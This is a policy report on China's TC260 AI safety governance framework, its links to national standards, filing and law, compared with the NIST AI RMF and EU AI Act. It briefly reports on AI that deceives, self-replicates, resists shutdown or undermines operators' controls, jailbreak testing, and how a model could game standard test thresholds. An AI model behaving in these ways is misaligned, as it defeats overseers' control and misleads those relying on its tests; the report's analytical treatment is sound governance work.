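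### The burden on ordinary users

Some of the advice to the public is reasonable. Anyone can leave an identity number out of a question to a chatbot, and this protects them even if the provider's security is poor. TC260 asks for much more when it tells people to avoid products that don't follow privacy principles, because users can't check a provider's servers to see whether it deletes conversations as promised.

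Reading the terms also takes time. Someone who uses ten AI services and needs half an hour for each agreement will spend five hours reading, and more when the terms change. She can then usually only accept the terms or go without the service, which is a particularly poor choice if her employer or her child's school requires it.

The best defence of this advice is that it is easy to give and doesn't cancel anyone else's duties. In version 1.0, TC260 also asked providers to explain their products in a user-friendly way and to prevent harm to users' health and property, and it proposed a system for public complaints. Advice can also help people immediately, while a new rule or technical standard may take years.

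Under one guideline, providers should "support users to undertake responsibilities of supervision and control" through documents such as consent forms and service agreements. This could shift responsibility from providers to users. A provider could follow the guideline well by giving users clear instructions and a simple way to stop the system. But it could also add a clause that makes users responsible for checking every answer, which they often can't do because they asked the chatbot about something they didn't know.

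The guidelines would also be better based on what a user could foresee and control, which the Supreme People's Court considers. Someone who tells a system to imitate a neighbour's voice can foresee the harm and easily avoid it, whereas a user who receives a confident but false answer about a tax deadline may have no reason to doubt it. The provider is better placed to prevent that error, or at least to warn users that the system makes mistakes about dates.

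In the bank example, the owner of a rural business may lose a loan because of a model she has never used. She can't choose its provider or read its terms, and she can't apply without giving the bank her financial records. Six of the 35 guidelines in version 1.0 are for the general public, and they would give her almost no protection against the biased recommendation. She depends on the bank to test the model, and she may not know that the bank uses one.

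## From framework to national standards

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 requires at least 90% of a model's answers to test questions to be free of the risks it lists. The framework contains no such figure. TC260 had already set the 90% threshold in February 2024, more than six months before it published version 1.0 of the framework, so at least some of the detail in Chinese AI standards is older than the framework.

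### Kinds of document

The letters at the start of a Chinese standard's number show its status. GB stands for *guobiao* (国标), "national standard", and GB without a further letter means the standard is mandatory. TC260 also publishes its own documents, which have no GB number.

| Document | Status | Example |
|---|---|---|
| GB | Mandatory national standard | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content |
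| GB/T | Recommended national standard | GB/T 45654-2025, on generative AI services |
| GB/Z | National guidance document | GB/Z 185-2026, on connecting agents |
| TC260 technical document | The committee's own requirements or guidelines | TC260-003, on generative AI services |
| TC260 practice guide | Practical advice on one method | TC260-PG-20233A, on labelling |

SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* notes that a technical document may later become a national standard. In the meantime, TC260 can revise it as the technology changes. In its official interpretation of TC260-005, a set of guidelines on the ethics of AI applications, TC260 (2026) promises regular updates as AI governance matures.

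A national standard takes longer. A committee such as TC260 proposes a project, and the Standardization Administration of China approves it. Institutes and companies then write a draft, the committee publishes it for comment, and the drafters revise it. The Standardization Administration and its parent agency, the State Administration for Market Regulation, issue the final text, which usually takes effect some months later. GB/T 45654-2025 was issued about eleven months after its public draft and took effect about six months after that.

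### The standards system of January 2025

On 26 January 2025, TC260 published a draft of its AI Safety Standards System (V1.0), with comments due by 21 February. The plan shows which AI safety standards China has and which it still needs. MLex's *China releases draft AI security-standards framework for public consultation* (2025) lists five categories: foundational standards, security management, key technologies, testing and evaluation, and products and applications.

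These categories describe what a standard is for, whereas the framework sorts risks by where they come from. TC260 therefore added an annex that links the two. The annex is based on version 1.0, so it covers the three groups of inherent risk and the four domains of application risk, but not the derivative risks that TC260 added to the framework eight months later. A company worried about poisoned training data could look under the data group to find the relevant standards.

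According to SESEC, TC260 had already published 12 recommended national standards, one technical document and three implementation guidelines on AI security. It was working on one mandatory standard, six recommended ones and another guideline. The total is 24, which is also the number of standards that Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* counts in the plan. If both counts refer to the same documents, two-thirds of the list already existed less than five months after version 1.0. If they took as long to develop as GB/T 45654, most of those existing documents must have been in preparation before the framework came out. The plan organised existing work as well as proposing new standards.

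The new proposals cover more of the frontier risks, but in early 2025 the plan was furthest along on cyberattacks, the frontier risk closest to TC260's traditional field. Concordia AI reports that the plan included both approved and unfinished standards on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. For loss of control, alignment with human values, agent safety and safety guardrails, TC260 had announced only that it intended to develop standards. One proposed standard, an "AI Safety Guardrails Construction Guide", would address loss of control, but Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was working on it.

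Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 opens consultation on draft "Artificial Intelligence Safety Standard System (V1.0)"* records that TC260 began processing comments on the draft on 21 February 2025. It is unclear whether a final or later edition followed. A revision would be useful because versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the framework changed the risk classes the annex relies on.

### The rules for generative AI services

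The most detailed standard covers generative AI services, meaning chatbots, image generators and similar products offered to the public. TC260, a committee of the Standardization Administration of China, released the first full set of requirements as TC260-003 on 29 February 2024, after a preliminary draft in October 2023. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the version now in force, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November.

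Both texts rest on almost the same list of 31 risks, in five groups:

- **Socialist core values:** eight kinds of content, including incitement to subvert state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information.
- **Discrimination:** nine kinds, including discrimination by ethnicity, belief, gender, age and health.
- **Commercial violations:** five kinds, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets.
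- **Other people's rights:** seven kinds of violation, such as defamation, breach of privacy and harm to physical or mental health.
- **Special services:** grossly inaccurate or unhelpful content in sensitive uses such as medical information and psychological counselling.

Under both TC260-003 and GB/T 45654, a provider has to check its training data and its model's answers and refusals. The thresholds are the same in both texts. In TC260-003, the sampling tests were requirements for the assessment that a provider submits when it files its service with the authorities. But GB/T 45654 has only two of the thresholds in its main clauses, and the others are in an appendix of methods "for reference".

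| Check | Threshold | Place in GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Reject it if over 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy" | Main clause |
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items; at least 96% must pass | Reference method |
| Training data, by software | At least 10% of the data; at least 98% must pass | Reference method |
| Safety of the model's answers | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | Main clause |
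| Size of the answer test | At least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | Reference method |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 from a bank of at least 500; it must refuse at least 95% | Reference method |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 from a bank of at least 500; it may refuse at most 5% | Reference method |

The standard is stricter than TC260-003 in one respect. Companies used to check 4,000 items from their training data as a whole, but a company that trains on text, images and video should now check 4,000 of each.

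The last row limits how many harmless requests a service may block, which version 1.0 of the framework did not do. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass simply by making its chatbot refuse everything politically sensitive.

But a chatbot could probably refuse every question on one subject and still pass. The question bank needs only 20 questions on each subject, which is 4% of a 500-question bank. A chatbot that refused only the questions about China's political system would refuse about 12 in a test of 300. The limit is 15, so it would usually pass.

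The test of unsafe answers has the same weakness. If 50 of the 2,000 questions in the bank concern gender discrimination, the minimum for that risk, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model that gets all of these wrong but answers the rest safely will score about 97.5%, well above the pass mark. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this.

Providers can also build their own question banks, so a company could write an easy test without breaking any numerical rule. The standard's coverage and update rules limit this a little, but none of them measures how hard the questions are. The bank should cover all 31 risks, every language the service supports and every kind of output, and the company should update it at least monthly. A keyword library of at least 10,000 terms, used to find unsafe content automatically, needs weekly updates.

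Other clauses turn general advice into requirements an inspector can check. The person who labels a piece of training data can't also review it. Users must have a convenient way to stop a company from training on what they type, such as an option no more than four clicks from the main screen. After an important update, the company must organise a new safety assessment.

### What changed between the drafts

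TC260-003 told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to consider AI's use for malware and for biological or chemical weapons. This passage would fit well in today's framework, but GB/T 45654 has no equivalent, and none of its 31 risks mentions weapons or loss of human control. A model that explained how to make a nerve agent might still fail under the listed risk to people's health, but the standard doesn't call for test questions on this.

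The drafters had removed the passage on long-term dangers before the framework existed, since it is already missing from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), the draft for comment of 17 May 2024. Four months later, TC260 included both weapons and loss of control in version 1.0 of the framework. The long-term dangers thus moved from the text that companies use for testing to a broader document with no tests. The drafters may have thought that a standard should cover only what a provider can measure, but as a result no standard for these services contained a test for those dangers.

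TC260 published version 1.0 between the May 2024 draft and the final standard, so comparing the two texts also gives some idea of the framework's influence. Version 1.0 lists a break in the supply of chips, software and tools as an inherent risk. TC260-003 and the May draft both required companies to assess the supply-chain security of their computing systems, especially whether supplies would continue, but the final standard doesn't. If the drafters had been revising the standard to match the framework, this requirement is one of the clauses they would have been most likely to keep.

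One addition to the final standard does fit the framework. Providers must regularly inspect their models for backdoors and deal with any they find, whereas the May draft mentioned backdoors only as a kind of attack to watch for. Version 1.0 also warns of backdoors, but they were already a familiar concern in cybersecurity, so the requirement may not have come from the framework. The final standard's references include TC260's labelling guide and the 2023 government measures on generative AI, but not the framework.

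The framework and the standard share some authors. CNCERT/CC, which organised version 2.0, helped draft both TC260-003 and GB/T 45654, as did Alibaba's and Huawei's cloud companies. The main drafters of TC260-003 include a Hong Yanqing, and those of GB/T 45654 include a Wang Yingchun. Two scholars with these names were among those who explained version 2.0 to the public. Ideas could easily pass between the texts through these people without either document being the source of the other.

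### Did the framework produce the labelling rules?

The labelling of AI-generated content is the strongest example of the framework's influence. According to the vendor Tech Jacks Solutions, the standard GB 45438-2025 covers both the visible and the hidden labels that TC260 had called for in version 1.0. The standard has been mandatory since 1 September 2025. Government measures that took effect at the same time require labelling, and the standard explains how to do it.

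Sheehan and Singer treat this as part of the framework's "track record of driving the creation of domestic AI standards". The claim that the framework drove the standards looks convincing if the timeline starts in September 2024, but much less so if it starts a year earlier.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2023 | TC260 releases a practice guide on labelling generative AI content |
| 29 February 2024 | TC260-003 requires labels on images and video to meet national rules and standards |
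| 17 May 2024 | The draft of GB/T 45654 repeats the requirement |
| 5 June 2024 | The industry ministry's standards guide includes safety labelling and content identifiers |
| 9 September 2024 | Version 1.0 of the framework calls for labelling standards |
| 26 January 2025 | TC260 publishes the draft standards system |
| 1 September 2025 | GB 45438-2025 and the labelling measures take effect |

Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes the practice guide as a supporting document for the 2023 government measures on generative AI. So TC260 began its work on labels because of an existing regulation, and it published a labeling method before the framework was released.

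The framework may still have raised the priority of the work or helped persuade officials that a voluntary guide was no longer enough. TC260's January 2025 plan listed one mandatory AI standard in development, probably this one, but it is unclear when drafting began. The framework can hardly have prompted the project if drafting began before September 2024. It may have prompted a later start, though the drafters would still have had the 2023 guide to build on.

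Officials and their advisers may also describe older projects as ways to carry out the framework. In a commentary on version 1.0 summarised by Concordia AI, researchers at the China Electronics Standardization Institute stressed the need for standards to implement the framework and gave the safety requirements for generative AI services as an example. But TC260-003, which sets out such requirements, was already several months old, and the institute is listed first among the organisations that drafted it.

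The grading standard is better evidence for Sheehan and Singer's view, since it grew out of an appendix to version 2.0. The mandatory standard for agents, by contrast, was already an approved project two months before version 3.0 gave agents their own appendix. SESEC expected new Chinese standards to follow the basic elements of version 1.0, and the grading standard does. For generative AI services and labelling, the framework mostly endorsed work that TC260 had already begun.

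### The industry ministry's standards

Like TC260, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) plans AI standards. It set out its own programme in the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024). The ministry asked for comments on a draft in January 2024 and issued the final guide on 5 June together with the CAC, the state planning agency and the Standardization Administration of China.

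The guide focuses mainly on developing AI as an industry. Six of its seven parts cover areas such as chips, data services, large models, robots and the use of AI in factories and hospitals. The seventh covers safety and governance, including planned standards for the safety of data, algorithms and models, for testing, and for ethical questions such as fairness and explainability. The four agencies wanted China to set more than 50 new national and industry standards and participate in at least 20 international ones by 2026.

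The CAC helped issue this guide and also directs the framework, so the overlap isn't simply a contest between two agencies. The plans also have different uses. A company building AI chips would find a set of standards in the ministry's guide for making its chips work with other firms' software, but little about this in TC260's plan.

The overlap grew in December 2024, when the ministry set up its own AI standards committee with a working group on safety and governance. According to Concordia AI, the committee's draft plan of 27 March 2025 included standards on risk classification, interpretability and agent safety, to be ready within two to three years. TC260 is also working on risk classification and agents. The ministry's committee concentrates on industry standards, which rank below national ones, so TC260's text should prevail if the two conflict. But until both sets of standards are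 final, a maker of factory robots may have to prepare for two ways of grading the same product's risk.

Some of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's work could fill gaps that TC260 has left. In late 2025 the ministry asked for comments on plans for 325 industry standards, according to GMT8 Press' *The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publicly solicits opinions* (2025). The planned standards include technical requirements for sharing information about security threats as part of AI governance. Version 1.0 called for sharing risk information but didn't explain how organisations should exchange it.

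In July 2026 the ministry also began to build a safety benchmark, a common set of tests for comparing models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a research centre under the ministry was looking for companies and experts to help. The centre argued that existing frameworks didn't meet complex governance needs and that the industry needed a standard testing platform.

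The benchmark is to measure content safety, alignment with values, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will combine human oversight with stress tests and automated "fuzzing", which feeds a system many unusual inputs to find what makes it fail. It also targets jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model past its safeguards.

Chen reports that the tests will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in GB/T 45654. The research centre helped draft that standard, so the benchmark probably uses its list. If so, giving every model the same test could solve the problem of companies writing their own easy questions, but the benchmark would also have the list's gaps. A chatbot could score well for avoiding insults and protecting trade secrets without being tested on whether it can help make a weapon or will obey a command to stop.

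## Whether the framework binds anyone

The framework is soft law, meaning guidance from a public body that no one is legally required to follow. Mark described version 1.0 to her law firm's readers as "non-binding yet helpful guidance". The practical effect of such guidance depends on whether the authorities can punish a company for ignoring it, whether regulators use it as a yardstick when applying other rules, and whether companies follow it because they expect compulsory rules later.

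### Penalties come from other laws

Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and formal government rules can create administrative penalties. A TC260 technical document is none of these, so an inspector can't fine a company simply for departing from the framework.

Ignoring the framework's advice may still break a binding rule. Suppose a company runs a public chatbot and, against TC260's advice, keeps no logs and deletes every earlier version of its model. The authorities can punish it for the missing logs, because the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Deleting the old models is probably lawful, since no general rule requires a chatbot company to keep them. The framework presents both as advice, so the company has to check the law to find out which one carries a penalty.

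Published cases follow this pattern. 环球网's *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (2026) describes a Beijing company whose app secretly recorded which other apps people installed and removed. Its AI portrait feature also used storage permissions it didn't need. The cyberspace authorities warned and fined the company under the Cybersecurity Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and other rules.

People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* describes two cases against individuals. Police detained a man in Jiangsu province who had used AI to invent a story about two officials being punished. In Shanghai, two people were sentenced to four years and 18 months in prison for developing an AI app that produced obscene content for profit, and both appealed. The authorities had punished privacy violations, rumours and obscenity long before chatbots existed. None of the three cases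 concerns the newer dangers in the framework, such as a model that resists shutdown.

### The binding rules

China has no single AI statute, so a company has to combine several sets of rules. The table lists the main ones.

| Rule | In force | Covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions on algorithmic recommendation | 1 March 2022 | Online services that use algorithms to select, rank or generate content | Let users turn off personalised recommendations; avoid unreasonable price differences between customers; file influential algorithms |
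| Provisions on deep synthesis | 10 January 2023 | Online services that generate or alter text, images, sound or video | Label synthetic content; remind users to get consent before altering someone's face or voice |
| Interim measures on generative AI | 15 August 2023 | Generative AI services for the public in China | Use lawful training data; prevent prohibited content; assess and file influential services |
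| Amended Cybersecurity Law | 1 January 2026 | Network operators and others | Protect networks and data; keep logs; stop illegal content |
| Interim measures on human-like interaction | 15 July 2026 | Products that imitate a person and interact emotionally with users | Protect users from emotional dependence, especially minors |

If no other law sets a penalty, a platform that breaks the algorithm provisions faces a fine of at most 100,000 yuan, a trivial amount for a large company.

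Filing has more force because it affects whether a company can launch its product. Article 17 of the interim measures on generative AI requires a security assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for social mobilisation. Such a service could influence what people think or move them to act together. Regulators have read this broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots. The provider submits its assessment to the provincial cyberspace office, along with material such as its data-labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions. The national CAC then reviews the filing.

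Shanghai alone had 38 newly filed services between June and September 2026, including Apple Intelligence, according to notices linked from 第一财经's *全国人大常委会将推进制定备案审查专门法律* (2026), a business news page.

Filing also shows that a document's formal status is a poor guide to its force. TC260-003 was a technical document like the framework, but a company that ignored it when filing risked being unable to launch. The framework has no comparable role in filing. If the CAC asked every applicant to show how it had dealt with the risks in version 3.0, the framework would become nearly compulsory without any change in its wording.

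The filing requirement does not cover all AI. The 2023 measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The measures therefore do not apply to a model still in the laboratory or a bank's internal assistant.

### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

The Cybersecurity Law ranks above the CAC's rules. The National People's Congress Standing Committee amended it in October 2025. This was the first change since the law took effect in 2017, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The 14-article amendment raises fines, extends the law's reach abroad and adds an article on AI.

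*Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the main paragraph of the new Article 20. Under that paragraph, the state is to support research on AI theory and algorithms, promote training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen "risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision". The paragraph assigns all of these tasks to the state and gives developers no test to run or deadline to meet. CSET likewise describes the AI additions as language about state support.

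Article 20 may matter more to regulators. Zou Xuegeng, the law professor whose commentary Cowhig translates, argues that it puts into statute the principle of giving development and security equal weight, which earlier rules on deep synthesis and generative AI had already established. Ministries write their rules under laws like this one. Fang Yu's *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变* calls the Cybersecurity Law the main legal basis for China's rules on online content. Article 20 could become a similar basis for rules on assessing AI risks, though regulators would still have to write them.

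The higher fines have a more immediate effect. Fang reports that the maximum fine for operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids and payment systems, rose from one million to ten million yuan. The amendment also specifically penalises large data leaks. If a power company's AI system leaked customer records on a large scale, these provisions would apply regardless of the framework.

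### A measuring stick for regulators

Wen Yuheng described version 3.0 as a measuring stick (*biaochi*, 标尺) for regulators, which is the clearest account of how a non-binding text might influence enforcement. In the interview on 杭州网, he concluded that companies should therefore measure themselves against it first.

The framework could affect how officials apply binding rules that use open terms. Many Chinese laws require companies to take "necessary measures" and let officials decide what was necessary. An official investigating a chatbot that leaked medical records could consult the framework to see what precautions TC260 considers normal. Any penalty would still come from the law, but the official would have used the framework to help decide whether the company had broken that law.

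Draft opinions on data for AI, which the National Data Administration has released for comment, would create another opening of this kind. According to IT之家, an AI company that has obeyed the law and taken "reasonable and necessary measures" against harmful output could cite this as grounds for reducing or removing its liability. A company that took no such measures and caused harm would be liable under the law. The reported text also calls for emergency procedures and a channel for users' complaints, but it doesn't mention the framework.

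A company could still use the framework as evidence that its precautions were reasonable. That evidence would be strongest where the company had followed specific advice, such as giving an agent access only to the data it needs.

Wen is a legal scholar who doesn't speak for the CAC, and he described what regulators can do rather than a case in which they had done it. No known penalty decision or inspection report relies on the framework. His account is still a prediction, but a plausible one, because the CAC guides the framework and enforces many of the binding rules, and its officials probably know the text well.

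### Complying early

Companies may also follow the framework because they expect its advice to become law. Geopolitechs thought version 1.0 was valuable mainly because it laid the groundwork for more detailed rules. Advisers to organisations encourage this expectation. According to a University of Hong Kong page on the amended Cybersecurity Law, for example, companies will probably face requirements for AI safety assessments, algorithm filing and ethical review.

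Chinese technology companies adjust before a binding rule takes effect. In July 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents as the effective date of new, binding rules on such services approached. The framework is not binding and has no effective date, so this case is only weak evidence that companies prepare for guidance.

Early compliance is also a gamble. A company that began labelling AI content when version 1.0 came out was about a year ahead of the compulsory labelling rules. A company that built a process for assessing its chip supplies would have found no such requirement in the final standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025. Large companies that helped to write both documents are better placed to guess which advice will become compulsory, while a small company has to comply with everything or wait.

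### Four routes into force

Guidance can gain legal force when a binding rule cites it, it becomes a mandatory standard, officials use it in filing, or a sector regulator adapts it.

| Route | Closest case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A binding rule cites the framework | None known | Not established |
| Its advice becomes a mandatory standard | The 2025 standard on labelling AI content | Partly; TC260 had begun work on labelling before version 1.0 |
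| Officials use it in filing | Providers had to use TC260-003, a separate document | None known for the framework itself |
| A sector regulator adapts it | TC260 is seeking authors for documents on finance, healthcare and broadcasting | None known; these would be TC260's own documents |

The mandatory standard for agents could become another example of the second route, although the government approved that project before version 3.0 came out.

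The table may have blanks where officials did use the framework. Provincial offices don't always publish their instructions to companies, and a bank regulator could borrow from the framework without naming it. Still, the framework has been public since September 2024, and a government that wanted to make it binding could have cited it openly by now.

### Must developers check for weapons misuse?

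According to some accounts of Chinese regulation, no rule requires developers to check their models for weapons misuse, a risk TC260 has warned about since version 1.0.

The legal texts largely support it. The algorithm provisions, the deep synthesis provisions, the interim measures on generative AI and the Cybersecurity Law don't mention testing a model for knowledge of such weapons. The deep synthesis provisions require a security assessment of some tools, including those that alter faces or voices and those that may affect national security. An official could stretch the national security category to cover a model that designs pathogens, but the provisions are about synthetic media and don't mandate a test for weapons knowledge. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law calls for the state to strengthen risk assessment but doesn't specify what developers should assess.

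Chinese law would still very likely apply to a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent. The interim measures ban content that laws and regulations prohibit, and the Cybersecurity Law forbids publishing information on how to make prohibited items. A provider that discovers illegal output has to stop it, correct the model (for example, through further training), and report the matter to the authorities.

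But they mostly apply after something has gone wrong. A provider could launch a chatbot without ever asking it about nerve agents, and would learn of the problem only when a user asked. A check before release would test what the model is able to do, for instance by having chemists question it with its safeguards removed. Such a check matters most for an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall it.

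The passage on weapons in TC260-003 came closest to an official instruction, but it set no test, and GB/T 45654-2025 has no equivalent passage. The claim is therefore accurate for the main AI rules if "check" means a dedicated test before release, but too strong if it means that providers have no legal duty to stop their services from giving weapons instructions.

### Is a general AI law coming?

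China is planning comprehensive AI legislation but has not passed it. The State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 listed an AI law among the drafts in preparation, but the 2025 plan dropped it. When the Cybersecurity Law gained its AI article that October, Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) described a turn towards sector-by-sector regulation.

Official statements on AI legislation became more ambitious in 2026. In March the legislature's Standing Committee promised only further research on it, according to *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (Cao and Jiang, 2026). By May a vice minister of justice was calling comprehensive AI legislation a priority for the year, according to *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (Global Times, 2026).

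The State Council's work plan, released the same month, was more cautious in substance. In the preface, the State Council promises to accelerate comprehensive legislation, but none of the 14 draft laws listed for submission to the legislature is about AI, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). The list is better evidence of timing than the preface because it names the body responsible for each draft.

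On 31 July the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said it would speed up work on an "Artificial Intelligence Law", IT之家 reports. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of one of the commission's departments, promised faster progress on "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which noted that China still had no dedicated national AI law. Three days later the Standing Committee ended its session with new laws on subjects from cross-border corruption to Antarctica, Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports, but none on AI.

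Local governments may act sooner. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), in the state magazine 瞭望, presents local AI legislation as a way to explore approaches for later safety rules. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation*, a Chinese law firm's newsletter on Mondaq, also favours starting with targeted rules and local trials. It proposes later moving algorithm registration and security assessments into higher-level law, which would make them easier to enforce.

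Some of what Wang described resembles version 3.0. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, a Vietnamese report, mentions safety standards for an AI system's whole life and sandboxes for each sector, with room to make and correct mistakes. Companies would get transition periods, and the government would regularly review how the rules worked. Developers and operators would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

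These ideas are common in Chinese policy, so the resemblance doesn't show that the planning agency took them from the framework. The duty to disclose would make the most practical difference if it were included in the final law. TC260 can ask a company to share an embarrassing failure with others in its industry, but under a statute the company could be fined for hiding it.

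## The framework beside the NIST AI RMF and the EU AI Act

The American AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and the European Union's AI Act cover many of the same topics as TC260's framework. The AI RMF is voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency. The AI Act is a binding law, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers of the most capable models can comply with it.

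### The American framework

NIST published the AI RMF on 26 January 2023, after several public drafts and workshops. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes its purpose as managing risks to individuals, organisations and society. OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies, calls it non-binding and aimed at organisations. NIST divides the work into four functions:

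- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for AI risks and what rules staff follow.
- **Map:** establish what a system is for, whom it affects and how it could harm them.
- **Measure:** test the system and track the risks.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, and act on them.

An airline applying the NIST AI RMF to a refund chatbot would name a manager with the power to switch it off. It would list the passengers the chatbot might mislead, test how often it quotes the wrong rule, and then decide whether that error rate is acceptable. NIST doesn't set a maximum rate, because it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate.

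NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is still the current edition. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the AI RMF's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In August 2026, the online version still carried a notice that a revision was in progress.

In the meantime, NIST has published narrower documents. National Law Review describes a draft that combines the AI RMF with NIST's cybersecurity framework. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act without instructions and undermine their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may also add a section on AI misuse and malfunction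 to its main guide for handling cyber incidents.

The US federal government also relies on promises from companies. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists the four commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia accepted on 29 September 2026: internal controls, a team to oversee them, an outside assessment, and a board committee to receive the results. The signed text leaves open whether these steps could later become law.

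### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act sorts applications by risk. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. High-risk uses, which include hiring and medical devices, require safeguards such as testing, documentation and human oversight. Companies that offer chatbots and some other products mainly have to disclose the use of AI, and the Act imposes no special duties on most other AI software.

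A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, which other companies can build into many products. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their abilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations has systemic risk. That threshold is a tenth of the one in China's draft export controls. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

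| Date | Rules that apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

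The last two dates come from an EU amendment that postponed the high-risk duties. National Law Review reported that the duties were due to start in August 2026 and that the amendment took effect in July 2026.

A company can sign the Code of Practice or show in another way that it complies with the EU AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is for developers of models with systemic risk. A developer of such a model that signs must write a safety framework at least two weeks before launch. The framework must set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that no model has reached. The developer may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it must send the EU's AI Office a report before release.

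METR (2025), an American organisation that tests AI models, has drafted a sample of such a framework. The sample commits a developer to specify when during training it will run tests, and to draw out a model's full ability, because a careless test could make a dangerous model look harmless.

### The three side by side

| | TC260's framework | NIST AI RMF | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Binding law with fines; signing the Code is optional |
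| Unit | Mainly the application, with a list of flaws in models | The organisation | The application and the general-purpose model |
| Whose harm counts | The public, society, the state and humanity | Individuals, organisations and society | People's health, safety and fundamental rights; for the strongest models, society as a whole |
| Risk tiers | Five levels, assigned by judgement | None | Fixed legal categories for applications; the developer's own tiers for the strongest models |
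| Frontier risks | Spread across several headings | No separate category; companion documents cover some | Cyberattack, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Evidence | Self-assessment, outside checks and official spot checks, all recommended | Tests and records, all recommended | Reports on the strongest models before release; technical files for high-risk uses |
| Revision | Yearly so far | One edition since 2023 | New legislation for the Act |

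The choice of unit determines who has work to do. Suppose a company sells hiring software and a customer-service chatbot, both built on another firm's language model. NIST's guidance covers how the company manages both products. Under the AI Act, the hiring software is high-risk, the main requirement for the chatbot is that users are told it is AI, and the firm that made the model has duties of its own. Under TC260's framework, each product would be graded by its setting, level of intelligence and scale.

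A European company can look up hiring in the EU AI Act and find its risk category, which is the same whether the software screens ten applicants a year or ten million. A Chinese grader can treat those two cases differently, but another grader might draw the line elsewhere. The European method is more predictable, while the Chinese one fits the danger better if the graders are competent.

TC260 revises its framework much faster than the EU can change a law. In the 杭州网 interview, Wen Yuheng describes the pace of Chinese AI governance as "small steps at a run" (小步快跑). If TC260 keeps to its schedule, it will publish version 4.0 before the EU's high-risk duties begin in December 2027. Fast revision is easier when compliance is voluntary, because a hospital can ignore badly drafted advice until the next edition, while a badly drafted law may force it to withdraw a useful product.

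NIST has published only one edition of its framework, but it adds new guidance more quickly through companion documents. An American company can get advice on agents from the October practices without waiting for a second edition. It has to know that those practices exist, whereas a Chinese company can find TC260's advice on agents in the framework itself.

### A process and a list

Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the AI RMF because both are non-binding and could lead to standards or regulation. The comparison is fair on those points, but the two texts would help a company with different problems.

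The airline could follow all four of NIST's functions conscientiously and still miss data poisoning if it had never heard of the danger and nobody thought of it while mapping the risks. TC260's list includes data poisoning and suggested countermeasures. If the airline already knew about poisoning but had no one with authority to delay the launch, NIST's advice on governance would be more useful.

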